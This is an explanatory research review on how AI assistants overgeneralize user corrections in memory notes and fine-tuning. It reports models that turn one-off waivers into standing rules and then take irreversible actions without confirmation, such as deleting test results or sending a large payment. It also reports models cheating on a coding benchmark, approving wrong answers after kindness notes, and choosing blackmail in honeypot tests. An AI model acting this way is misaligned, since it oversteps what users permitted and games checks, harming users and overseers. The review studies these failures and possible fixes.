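With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the needed check in 66% to 81% of episodes, depending on the kind of scenario, and Opus 4.7 did so in 35% to 58%. Without memory, both did so less than 1% of the time. The chores all involved coding, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday matters such as housing and education.

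In one case, Sonnet 4.6 deleted some test results after the user told it there was no need to check. In a later session, a user asked it to apply the month-end payment settings, which would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified outside account. The model questioned the payment in all ten runs without the note, but applied the settings in all ten runs with it.

A judge model compared 599 notes with the users' instructions on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93% of the notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average.

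Some of this broadening is debatable. "You don't need to keep asking me" sounds like a lasting request, and the researchers had asked the models for notes that would help the user in future sessions. Other cases are clearer, such as one in which a user said "you don't need to confirm with me on this" about deleting a scheduled job. In its note, Opus 4.7 wrote the rule "Do not ask for confirmation on destructive/irreversible actions" and quoted the user's words right after it.

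A remark about speed had a similar effect. When users said "you should prioritize speed here", only 32 of 575 notes limited the priority to that task. Sonnet 4.6 then took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of episodes, even though the user had never mentioned confirmation or safety checks.

A toddler who mistakes "don't get the toys out, we're leaving" for a household rule may learn otherwise the next day, when a parent gets the toys out. If an assistant makes a similar mistake and has stopped asking questions, its user has fewer chances to notice and may learn of it only when something goes wrong.

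### Notes compared with full transcripts

Giving models the transcript instead of their own note reduced the harm in most cases but did not eliminate it. The table shows how often each model acted unsafely in the 200 scenarios that required going back to the user.

| Model | No memory | Transcript | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17% | 54% |
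| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 11% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 2% | 5% |

The newer Sonnet and Opus models did much better with notes than their predecessors. But for Opus 4.8, the transcript was as harmful as the note, so a more faithful note might not have helped much. For Sonnet 4.6, the transcript cut unsafe actions by more than half. Some of that improvement may have come from the format rather than the wording, because a rule is more prominent in a short note than in the middle of a conversation.

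Transcripts were no safer in one kind of scenario, where the model had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of them harmful. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of these episodes with either kind of memory. Liang and colleagues do not know why. The model may have treated the "reviewed" label and the earlier waiver each as a reason not to ask.

Reading the notes did not reliably show which ones were dangerous. Notes that the judge placed on the middle level or below still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for notes on the highest level. These milder notes could still be broader than the original instruction, which typically sat one level above the bottom, so some of the harm may have arisen when the notes were written rather than when they were read. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's permission notes stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the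 Claude models, but the notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions in every comparison.

### How far the results apply

These rates do not measure how often assistants misuse their memory in ordinary work. Liang and colleagues scripted the original sessions and designed every later scenario to fall outside the memory's scope and to contain a problem the model could miss. Most real tasks contain no such problem. If one task in 500 did, a model that failed 80% of those tasks would act unsafely about once in 625 tasks, which might still be too often for an assistant that handles payments.

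Real assistants also choose among many notes from months of use, whereas the models in the study automatically received one short memory. Adding an unrelated user profile of about 1,200 characters to the note changed the rates by at most five percentage points. The longest profile, at about 2,300 characters, lowered Sonnet 4.6's rate from 80% to 53%, as fewer of its notes stated a standing rule. The other models showed no comparable, consistent drop.

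Five of the six models came from Anthropic, and models from other companies may behave differently. All the scenarios also lay outside the memory's scope, so a model that ignored its notes completely would have done very well, even though its user would have had to keep confirming the deletion of to-do files. To measure this error too, the researchers would need to add harmless chores like the original ones and count unnecessary questions.

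Gradual broadening could also be a problem over long use. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how ordinary conversations can slowly corrupt the files that set an agent's default behavior. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, gives the example of a preference for fast checkout that gradually becomes permission to skip purchase confirmation.

### Requests for kindness and for strictness

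Liang and colleagues also tested whether a request about feedback in one session would affect how models judged later work. In some sessions, users described a painful event, asked for kindness and mentioned a hobby where criticism would hurt. In others, users complained that lax feedback had missed their errors, with consequences such as a failed exam. The models wrote notes and later reviewed math solutions, arguments and poems that users said were their own. The table gives some of the largest and smallest effects that the researchers highlight.

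| What the user had asked for | Later mistake | Model | No memory | With notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness | Approving a wrong math solution | Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 29% |
| Kindness | Approving a wrong math solution | Opus 4.7 | 16% | 22% |
| Kindness | Preferring the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 5 | 53% | 84% |
| Strictness | Finding a flaw in a sound argument | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | about 60% |
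| Strictness | Finding a flaw in a sound argument | Fable 5 | 4% or less | 54% |

One student who had failed an exam asked for some kindness that night. The student was also repairing an old bicycle and couldn't face hearing what was wrong with it. In a later session, Opus 4.7 reviewed a probability problem and wrongly confirmed that 66/1326 equals 12/221 rather than 11/221. It missed this error with nine of its ten memory notes about kindness, compared with two of ten runs without memory.

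Requests for strictness had larger effects on the review of arguments. This may be partly because about 92% of the strictness notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, compared with 48% of the kindness notes. The result rests on only 40 sound arguments, but strictness notes also lowered the grades that all five Claude models gave to strong olympiad proofs.

The strictness result is less clearly an error of scope. A student who is tired of lax marking probably wants strict feedback on the next assignment too. The models went wrong by treating a request to catch errors as evidence that the work contained errors. Even a note with an accurate scope might not prevent that.

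Fable 5 rarely overextended permission to skip confirmation in one study, but in the other it invented flaws in more than half of the sound arguments when its memory contained notes about strictness. A general tendency to ignore memory therefore can't explain its good record on permissions.

In a third study, models wrote notes while correctly updating outdated software tests. These notes led some of the models to cheat more on a coding benchmark whose tests contradict the specification. The increase was larger in newer Sonnet and Opus models. Cheating rose by 16 percentage points for Sonnet 5, compared with 4 for Sonnet 4.6, and by 45 points for Opus 4.8, compared with 19 for Opus 4.7. Fable 5 barely changed, going from 18% to 19%.

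### Preferences in the wrong place

Several benchmarks test more models on a related problem, the use of stored preferences where they don't apply. Researchers usually write the memories or the conversations behind them, and the memories mostly concern one person's tastes and beliefs. These tests are therefore better evidence about whether models limit a preference to the situations where it applies than about whether they can infer unstated norms.

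In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked six models 1,700 questions, with and without various memory systems. The test penalizes irrelevant personal references, excessive agreement with the user and repetitive answers. Adding memory lowered scores by a relative 26.2% to 61.1%. Some decline is unsurprising, because a model with no information about a user can't bring up the user's hobbies. But the declines were large even on questions unrelated to the user's interests, where GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 99.9 to 38.0 with one memory system. The models are now old, and more than half of the questions measure repetition, which has little to do with scope.

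In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models. The median model let a memory from one area of life intrude on an unrelated question in 53% of cases, and went along with the user's stored beliefs in about 97% of cases where it should have answered objectively. The researchers had searched for questions that were difficult for models, and they counted a question as failed if any of three attempts failed. A model that fails 53% of questions by this standard fails between 22% and 53% of individual attempts (1 − 0.47^(1/3) = 0.22). GPT-5.2 let memories intrude in only 4% of cases, far fewer than most models, but it still deferred to stored beliefs on 59% of the questions about them.

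A model can score low on a memory benchmark for reasons other than applying a memory too widely. One part of *MemSyco-Bench*, by Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), tests whether a model respects the scope of a memory. For instance, a user's taste for concise writing should not override the detailed requirements of a team report. Qwen3-8B, a small model, was right 70.0% of the time with the full conversation but only 13.3% with memories from Mem0, a widely used memory system. Yet the share of answers that wrongly followed a memory rose only from 24.7% to 27.0%. Most of the added errors must have had another cause, perhaps that Mem0 had dropped details the model needed. With another system, MemGPT, the share that wrongly followed a memory rose much more, to 51.7%.

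Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested norms more directly in *BenchPreS*. They gave models a user's preferences for jokes, emojis or a nickname, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a loan officer. Human annotators had decided which preferences suited each message. All the models could recall every preference when asked, so any failure came from misjudging when to apply it. The next table shows the effect of adding an instruction to use only suitable preferences.

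| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied: default | With the instruction | Suitable preferences applied: default | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

By default, the models often treated a preference as a rule for all occasions. The instruction reduced this considerably with little downside, so the models could often recognize an unsuitable preference but didn't do so unprompted. The hint in the group chats had a similar effect on the two strongest models tested there. But the cases in *BenchPreS* are deliberately clear, and a model that avoids joking with a tax official might still misjudge a colleague's arbitrary rule about clients.

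Removing memories before the model sees them is a blunter solution. When Pulipaka and colleagues admitted only memories whose wording was close enough to the question's, they eliminated intrusions from other areas of life. But the models then generalized too little, failing on 97% of the questions where a memory would have helped, up from 20%. Most preference benchmarks would not reveal the original overgeneralization because, as *Always-On Agents* points out, they reward a model for following preferences but not for rightly setting one aside.

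The consequences can be more serious when a model takes actions. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models professional tasks along with memories of the user's private habits. For example, a model merging a large product catalog for a user who skims novels might choose a quick validation of the data over a thorough one. Depending on the model, 38% to 83% of the critical settings got worse with such memories, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral ones. The results with neutral memories show that merely having something in memory does little damage.

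Dabas and colleagues had refined the scenarios to maximize this effect, so their percentages are also worst cases. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "quick" in both the memory and the software's settings. When the researchers removed the overlap by reassigning memories to other tasks, 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% in GPT-5.4.

### What memory systems leave out

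Dabas and colleagues also had three memory systems extract the user's habits from conversations. The systems often dropped the personal context and stored a preference as a general directive, much as the Claude models did in their permission notes. This suggests that overgeneralizing when writing memories is not limited to Claude models or to the wording of Liang and colleagues' instructions. Some newer designs, such as *HabitusMem* (2026), record the scope of each memory separately.

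Memory systems can also keep a mistake and lose its correction. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, then asked a question that the misconception would lead a model to answer incorrectly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned a correct answer for the user's mistaken one in 1.6% of cases when it had the full conversation, and in 40.2% when it had extracts from the memory system Mem0 instead. The effect was largest on moral questions and much smaller on scientific ones.

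Bensal and colleagues blame the extraction step, which tends to store snippets of what the user said without the context that corrected it. With Mem0, the rate on the moral questions was almost the same whether the assistant had challenged the misconception (42.1%) or supported it (43.7%). The rate fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the error.

At work, corrections usually come from the user, so a system that favors the user's words would probably keep them. It might still omit the assistant's draft, leaving "Don't copy the client on this" with no record of what "this" was.

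### Notes that degrade with rewriting

Assistants may also revise their notes as they learn more, and each revision could drop a condition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested GPT-5.4 on 19 abstract puzzles that it had solved without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions, updating its notes after each puzzle. After repeated rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to about 54%. When it wrote the notes from all the solutions at once, its accuracy stayed at 100%, so the solutions themselves did not cause the drop.

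Accuracy fell less in a broader test of 33 puzzles, from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, averaged over ten runs. The larger fall on the 19 puzzles is probably exaggerated because that test used puzzles the model had already got right.

Four stronger or more recent systems that managed their own notes all improved at first and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 40% without memory, rose to 58% with it, and fell to 48% by step 400. GPT-5.5 ended at 68%, below the 78% it scored without memory.

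To find out which part of the process did the damage, Zhang and colleagues varied what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes.

| What the model could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete notes, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add notes, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw record and write no notes | 76.6% |

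Zhang and colleagues single out rewriting as the most damaging step. But banning rewriting, so that the model could only add notes, raised accuracy by about 7 points, and then hiding the old notes raised it by another 20. The old notes seem to have misled the model as it wrote new ones. Deleting notes helped, perhaps because it removed some of the bad ones.

The researchers also found that repeated summarizing removed the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, lessons about one kind of task misled the model on a similar task that required an extra step. "Don't copy clients until they sign" could lose its condition in the same way. If each revision had a 90% chance of preserving "until they sign", the condition would have a 35% chance of surviving ten revisions (0.9^10). Zhang and colleagues studied lessons from puzzles and simulated tasks, not corrections from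 people, so the rate at which real office notes lose their conditions is unknown.

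## Experiments on corrections trained into a model's weights

A correction is much harder to edit in a model's weights than in a memory note, which anyone can edit if they notice it is overstated. Fine-tuning a model on a correction can also change how the model handles unrelated tasks.

Suppose the email assistant's developers fine-tune it on a hundred emails about Arden's draft prices, all from before Arden signed and all with Arden left off. Training adjusts the weights to make such emails more probable. The same weights produce everything else the assistant writes, including price lists for Brook and delivery schedules, so the adjustment can change those too. The emails also don't show where the behavior should stop, because five of the six rules that fitted the manager's two corrections fit all hundred emails as well.

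### One sentence of feedback

Stephan and colleagues carried out the first direct study of this problem in 2024. They used 100 single sentences of feedback, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss," each meant to apply in some situations and not others. They wrote 50 and had OpenAI's GPT-4 write the other 50. Then they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on one sentence at a time.

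Existing methods that taught the feedback well also tended to spread it to requests where it didn't belong. The researchers' remedy, C3PO, gives the model examples from both sides of the boundary:

1. GPT-4 reads the feedback and lists kinds of request where it might apply.
2. For each kind, GPT-4 writes some requests inside the scope and some near-scope ones, which look similar but call for the usual answer. A third set of unrelated requests comes from an existing collection. Each piece of feedback gets 960 near-scope and 960 unrelated requests.
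3. Mistral answers every request as it normally would. For requests inside the scope, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training moves the model toward the revised answers inside the scope and holds it to its old answers everywhere else.

The last step minimizes a sum of three losses, where λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly to protect the old behavior:

L = L_preference(inside) + λ₁ L_old(unrelated) + λ₂ L_old(near-scope)

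The preference loss compares the revised answer y⁺ with the original answer y⁻. If π₀ gives the model's probabilities before training and π gives them now, the loss for one request is

−log σ( log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the revised answer and halves that of the original, the loss falls to 0.22. A question about the Haitian revolution never enters this term, so the term does nothing to protect the model's answer to it. The other two losses do, because they rise whenever the model becomes less likely to give its old answers.

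The first score in the table runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the model follows the feedback than before. The second score is the average size of the change, in either direction, outside the scope. The combined score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Follows feedback inside its scope | Changes behavior outside it | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
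| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus old answers outside the scope | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Preference loss alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

Adding the two protective losses to the preference loss reduced the change outside the feedback's scope by about 70% and made the model follow the feedback better within it. Some of the remaining 0.15 may be noise, because the score ignores the direction of change, so random variation between two answers raises it.

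The combined score weights both errors equally, which won't suit every norm. The model still followed the feedback most reliably when it was in the prompt. But by these figures, the prompt is preferable to C3PO only if missed cases matter at least roughly three times as much as spread.

C3PO leaves the problem of inferring scope to GPT-4, which determines which requests the feedback covers. The feedback often specifies this, as when it mentions emails to one's boss, but "Don't copy the client on this" leaves the scope unstated. If GPT-4 interpreted that as covering all clients, C3PO would train the model to follow the wrong rule. The test would probably not detect the error, because the test requests came from the same generated categories as the training requests, and GPT-4 judged most of the answers.

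An office would also need to train in many corrections. Stephan and colleagues trained the weight changes for two pieces of feedback separately, then added them together. In ten such pairs, the model followed both about as well as it had followed each alone. That is encouraging, though most offices have far more than two rules.

### Later work on learning from feedback

Researchers have since made progress in learning more from each piece of feedback, but have given less attention to how broadly a model applies the lesson. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. The four open challenges they name are the quality of feedback, the design of tools that produce it, malicious feedback and the lack of theoretical guarantees, but not how broadly lessons are applied. They add that it remains unclear when verbal feedback lets a model learn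 from fewer examples.

Part of the progress comes from keeping the words of the feedback. Training often reduces feedback to a number. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* that "redundant but correct" and "compact but has many typos" could both be scored 0.8. A score for the assistant's email would likewise not show that the manager objected to the copy line. Luo and colleagues train the model on answers paired with the full text of the feedback, and report results as good as or better than those of strong score-based methods.

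Other work reduces the number of judgments people have to make. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model on creative writing and collected new expert feedback whenever further training stopped helping. They recovered 80% of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples, and all of it with three times fewer.

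The closest work to everyday correction is by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. Their method uses whatever the user says next. After the user replies, the same model looks at its own answer again with the reply in view. Each word of the answer then gets a score:

A = log [ π(word | conversation and reply) / π(word | conversation) ]

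Training makes words with negative scores less likely. If a user asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and complains, the extra words look like a mistake, so they get negative scores. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay close to zero.

With simulated users, this worked quickly. One user preferred concise, casual and beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 interactions, a judge model preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time. In another test, the user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behavior.

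At any given time, these users wanted the same style in every answer, so a model couldn't lose points by applying it too widely. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email in a formal, professional tone, and words such as "Hey" get strongly negative scores. The update is meant to make future work emails more formal, but it includes no casual messages to keep the model's style from changing elsewhere, so a note to a friend might become more formal too. The models mostly held steady or improved on general benchmarks of knowledge and instruction-following, but those benchmarks don't measure this effect.

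*SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) addresses which rules apply to which queries. The system starts from a written set of rules and three example queries. One test used 30 discount rules for pricing a shopping cart. A model splits the text into separate rules, invents up to 16,000 new queries and checks which rules each one needs. It answers each query with only those rules in its prompt, and is then trained to give the same answer without them. This worked better than showing the model every rule for every query. Working out which rules apply before training therefore seems to help, at least when the conditions are written into the rules, as they are for discounts.

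*Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* describes a simpler method in which a model answers with the feedback in its context, then trains on that answer with the feedback removed. The method worked with very little data, but in preliminary tests, later training could make models worse at following rules they had already learned.

### When a narrow lesson changes the whole model

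The effects can spread well beyond emojis. In 2025, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned models to write code with security holes. In conversations unrelated to code, the models also began to behave in ways their developers would consider harmful. The researchers named this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of it disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course.

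That control resembles the reasons some parents give for a prohibition, from which a child can learn how far it extends. Thousands of lines of insecure code with no explanation are evidence that whoever wrote them is careless or malicious. If the same code is for a security course, it can be explained without malice, so the model has less basis for generalizing to bad behavior elsewhere.

The 2026 paper traced the effect to a small set of patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The patterns existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the bad training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Narrow training seems to have strengthened a character the model could already play.

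In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the lesson is harmless. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 208 examples, going through the set three times. In each example, a user asks for a species of bird and the model gives a name that was current in the 19th century but isn't now. The model then behaved as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, and when asked how many states the US has, it answered 38.

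The researchers call this weird generalization and explain it with Bayes' rule. Let D be the training examples. A modern assistant would hardly ever give only outdated names, so D is strong evidence against the model's usual persona. At least two alternatives remain: the assistant belongs to the 19th century in general (broad), or only when naming birds (narrow). Both predict the same answers to questions about birds, so

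P(broad | D) / P(narrow | D) = 1 × P(broad) / P(narrow)

How GPT-4.1 generalized depended entirely on its prior. Before fine-tuning, it had learned from many texts by 19th-century writers and presumably none by people who used 19th-century language only when naming birds.

This result is compatible with the size principle. Under that principle, 208 bird questions in a row should favor a rule about birds only if they are a random sample of the cases the rule covers. Fine-tuning of this kind rewards the model for predicting the answers, not for predicting which questions come up. The questions are like the warden's patrol at the Glerks' end of the island, which would have found only Glerks under either rule. More questions about birds would therefore give the model no reason to prefer the narrow lesson.

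### What keeps a lesson narrow

If the prior explains the spread, training for longer or at a different pace shouldn't reduce it much. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules, and none made the model better aligned elsewhere without fitting the narrow data less well. They could also partly predict how misaligned the trained model's answer to a question would be from the original model's activations on that question. The original model therefore partly determines where a lesson spreads.

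Betley and colleagues cite related work by Turner and others on harmful medical advice, in which a narrow version of the bad behavior required a larger change to the weights than a broad version that performed equally well on the training data. Fine-tuning may favor the broad version because it requires a smaller change. This preference would act like a prior, but Betley and colleagues had not yet run this test on the bird names.

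Examples of where the lesson doesn't apply seem to help more. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on harmless personal details that matched Hitler's biography, such as a taste for Wagner, and the model took on his whole persona. They then gave those examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved answers, which made up 97% of the dataset. The resulting model behaved like Hitler only when the formatting appeared. The ordinary answers seem to have limited where the model applied the lesson, as the near-scope and unrelated requests did in C3PO.

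*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. A Bayesian learner should respond this way, because a rule about code alone can't explain bad medical advice. Developers could therefore vary the examples to make a correction apply widely, or add contrasting cases to keep it narrow.

### Training on the reason for a rule

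Anthropic considers the risk of broad lessons when deciding how to train Claude. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that training on even quite narrow behavior often has broad effects on the model's understanding of who it is. For example, if Claude were trained to follow the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" even when this doesn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. The constitution reports no experiment on this rule, but the bird names make the worry plausible. In response, Anthropic explains its rules wherever it can.

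Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether explanations help. They used fictional scenarios called honeypots, which give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after different kinds of fine-tuning. A token is a word or part of one.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
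|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also discusses its ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

About 10,000 demonstrations of good behavior made only a modest difference, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice conversations looked much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model took no actions, but they worked with a small fraction of the data. However, the better datasets differed in more than the reasons they gave. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution, misalignment rose to 19%. That rewriting could have improved the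 advice in several ways.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide a cleaner test of whether a reason changes what a model learns from the same examples. They first trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences. One copy's documents explained that the cheeses were preferred because they were affordable, and the other's that they were preferred because they were American. Both copies were then fine-tuned on identical examples of the preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first model tended to favor affordable options in art, transportation and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Since the fine-tuning was identical, this difference came from the reasons in the earlier documents.

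More detailed rules can also improve generalization. The same researchers compared five bare rules with two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the rules and one that added subrules. Both longer versions reduced misalignment. Explanations were better than subrules at stopping a model from reinterpreting its rules to excuse breaking them. Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its rules this way 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

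In a smaller experiment, reported in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned a small model on math problems whose final answers were boxed. The model then boxed only 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also included the sentence that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the figure rose to 94.5%. The word "always" indicates how far the rule goes, but the sentence doesn't explain why anyone would want boxes, so it is a statement of scope even though it looks like a reason. A neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, which the researchers could not explain.

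Explaining the reasons for rules may help less when later training works against those rules. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught models the same rules with and without reasons, then rewarded the models for breaking them, and found that the reasons made little difference.

These results are good evidence that a stated reason can steer how a model generalizes, but weaker evidence that reasons work better than a clear statement of where the rule applies. In most of the tests, wider generalization also counted as success, whereas an employer would often want the stated reason to narrow a rule, as in "don't copy clients until they sign, because one of them mistook a draft figure for an offer". The security course comes closest to testing this.

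### Why this is a poor comparison with children

A three-year-old who objects to Max has usually seen one demonstration or a few. The training sets in these experiments are much larger.

| Lesson | What the model trained on |
|---|---|
| One sentence of feedback, with C3PO | Hundreds of requests inside the scope, plus hundreds near and outside it |
| Thirty discount rules | Up to 16,000 generated queries |
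| Outdated bird names | 208 examples, three times each |
| One user's preferred style | 50 simulated interactions to reach an 85% win rate |
| Good behavior in honeypots | About 10,000 transcripts |

In the first two rows, people supplied only a sentence in one case and some written rules with three queries in the other. Models generated the rest, except for C3PO's unrelated requests, which came from an existing collection. But any inference about scope happened before training, when a model read the sentence or the rules and worked out where they applied. Fine-tuning then stored the result. These experiments are therefore better evidence about whether weights can store a rule along with its limits than about whether a model can infer the rule from a few corrections.

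The experiment with bird names comes closer to learning from examples alone, since nobody told the model what the names had in common. But the model had 208 examples and still generalized much too broadly. A child who says "goed" has also applied a pattern too widely, but the child keeps hearing "went" for years, while the model received no further training after the bird names.

The experiment with 50 interactions came closest to using only a handful, but the model was learning a preference for short, casual answers, a style that would have been very common in its original training text. None of these experiments trained a model's weights on two or three corrections about an arbitrary office rule and then tested it with emails on either side of the rule's boundary.

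## Evidence on how to give and record corrections

Most people who correct an assistant can't retrain it. They can only choose what to tell it and, sometimes, how its software records what they said. Zhou and colleagues studied what happened to such corrections in two months of one person's real work with coding agents, using 32 transcripts of about a million tokens each. They found 142 cases where an agent violated one of the user's corrections. They turned 19 of these into new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had removed its temporary files, and used the other 123 to build stores of rules and memories.

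### Having a correction and acting on it

Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

| What the model had | Checks met |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by the memory system Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit conditions, checked during the work | 70.1% |

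The models still failed 45% of the checks with every rule in view. This is undergeneralization, since the models didn't apply rules that covered the new tasks. But they don't seem to have interpreted the rules too narrowly. Picking out the relevant rules in advance didn't help, and it should have if the models had trouble identifying which ones applied. Zhou and colleagues saw agents lose track of a rule while working, or treat it as less important than finishing the task.

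A model can fail in this way even when a rule is completely clear. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-70B had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. Researchers told it to assume they were, read from left to right, and change its answer at the first counterexample. This helped with short and medium sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. The model is old, and newer ones can presumably manage longer sequences.

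The setup that scored 70.1% added both explicit conditions and a checker, so the diagnostic can't show how much each contributed. The percentages also come from one user, and Zhou and colleagues chose corrections that this user had needed to repeat. Including corrections that worked the first time would have raised all the scores.

### How people correct assistants at work

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 38% of these episodes the agent had violated an explicit constraint, and in 27% it had misread the request, for example by building an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted numbered pages.

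A judge model attributed 36% of the episodes to the agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, and only 15% to an ambiguous or incomplete instruction. So better-worded corrections might prevent only a minority of these problems. The estimate is rough, because the judge could not determine the cause in 27% of episodes and agreed with human experts about causes only 72% of the time.

Some of the objections were about what the agent had permission to do. In 10% of episodes the agent did more than the developer had asked, sometimes by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. *Wink* (2026), a review of hundreds of coding sessions that users had marked "Dislike", also lists unrequested changes as a common complaint.

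Problems tended to recur. After a session with at least one such episode, the next session in the same project had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without one. This could be because agents forget corrections, or because some projects are harder than others.

Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of the fixes visible in the transcripts came only after the developer pushed back. The study counted a problem only if a developer had complained about it, so this figure is weak evidence of how often agents catch their own mistakes.

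Estimates of how often people correct agents depend heavily on what counts as a correction. In a collection of almost 18,000 sessions, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. Tang and colleagues, whose data included an earlier part of the same collection, found only about one breakdown for every 20 user messages in command-line sessions. They required quoted evidence and recorded each breakdown once, whereas Baumann and colleagues classified each message separately and included reports that something still didn't work. Many of those reports concern faulty code rather than norms.

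Both studies cover developers who chose to make their sessions public. Nobody seems to have published a comparable record of how office staff correct an assistant that writes their emails.

### Recording corrections as rules with checks

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built in response to their diagnostic, works in five steps:

1. A model reads each user message for a correction that should last. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" is temporary, so the system doesn't store it. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" becomes a rule for that project.
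2. The model extracts the behavior, scope, conditions and exceptions, and supports them with the user's exact words. If an existing rule already covers the correction, the model revises that rule instead of adding another.
3. If the meaning or scope is still unclear, the rule stays inactive and the agent never sees it.
4. For a clear rule, the system tries to write a check and tests it on three to nine examples. Some follow the rule, some break it, and at least one falls outside it. A second model labels the examples without seeing the intended answers. If no version of the check passes, the system keeps the rule as advice.
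5. In later tasks, the system selects the rules that apply, checks the agent's actions, files and draft replies, and can ask for up to three revisions.

Suppose a user says, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." A check for this instruction passes if the agent rewords the comment but keeps the reason, and fails if the agent keeps the workaround but deletes the reason. The check applies only to this project.

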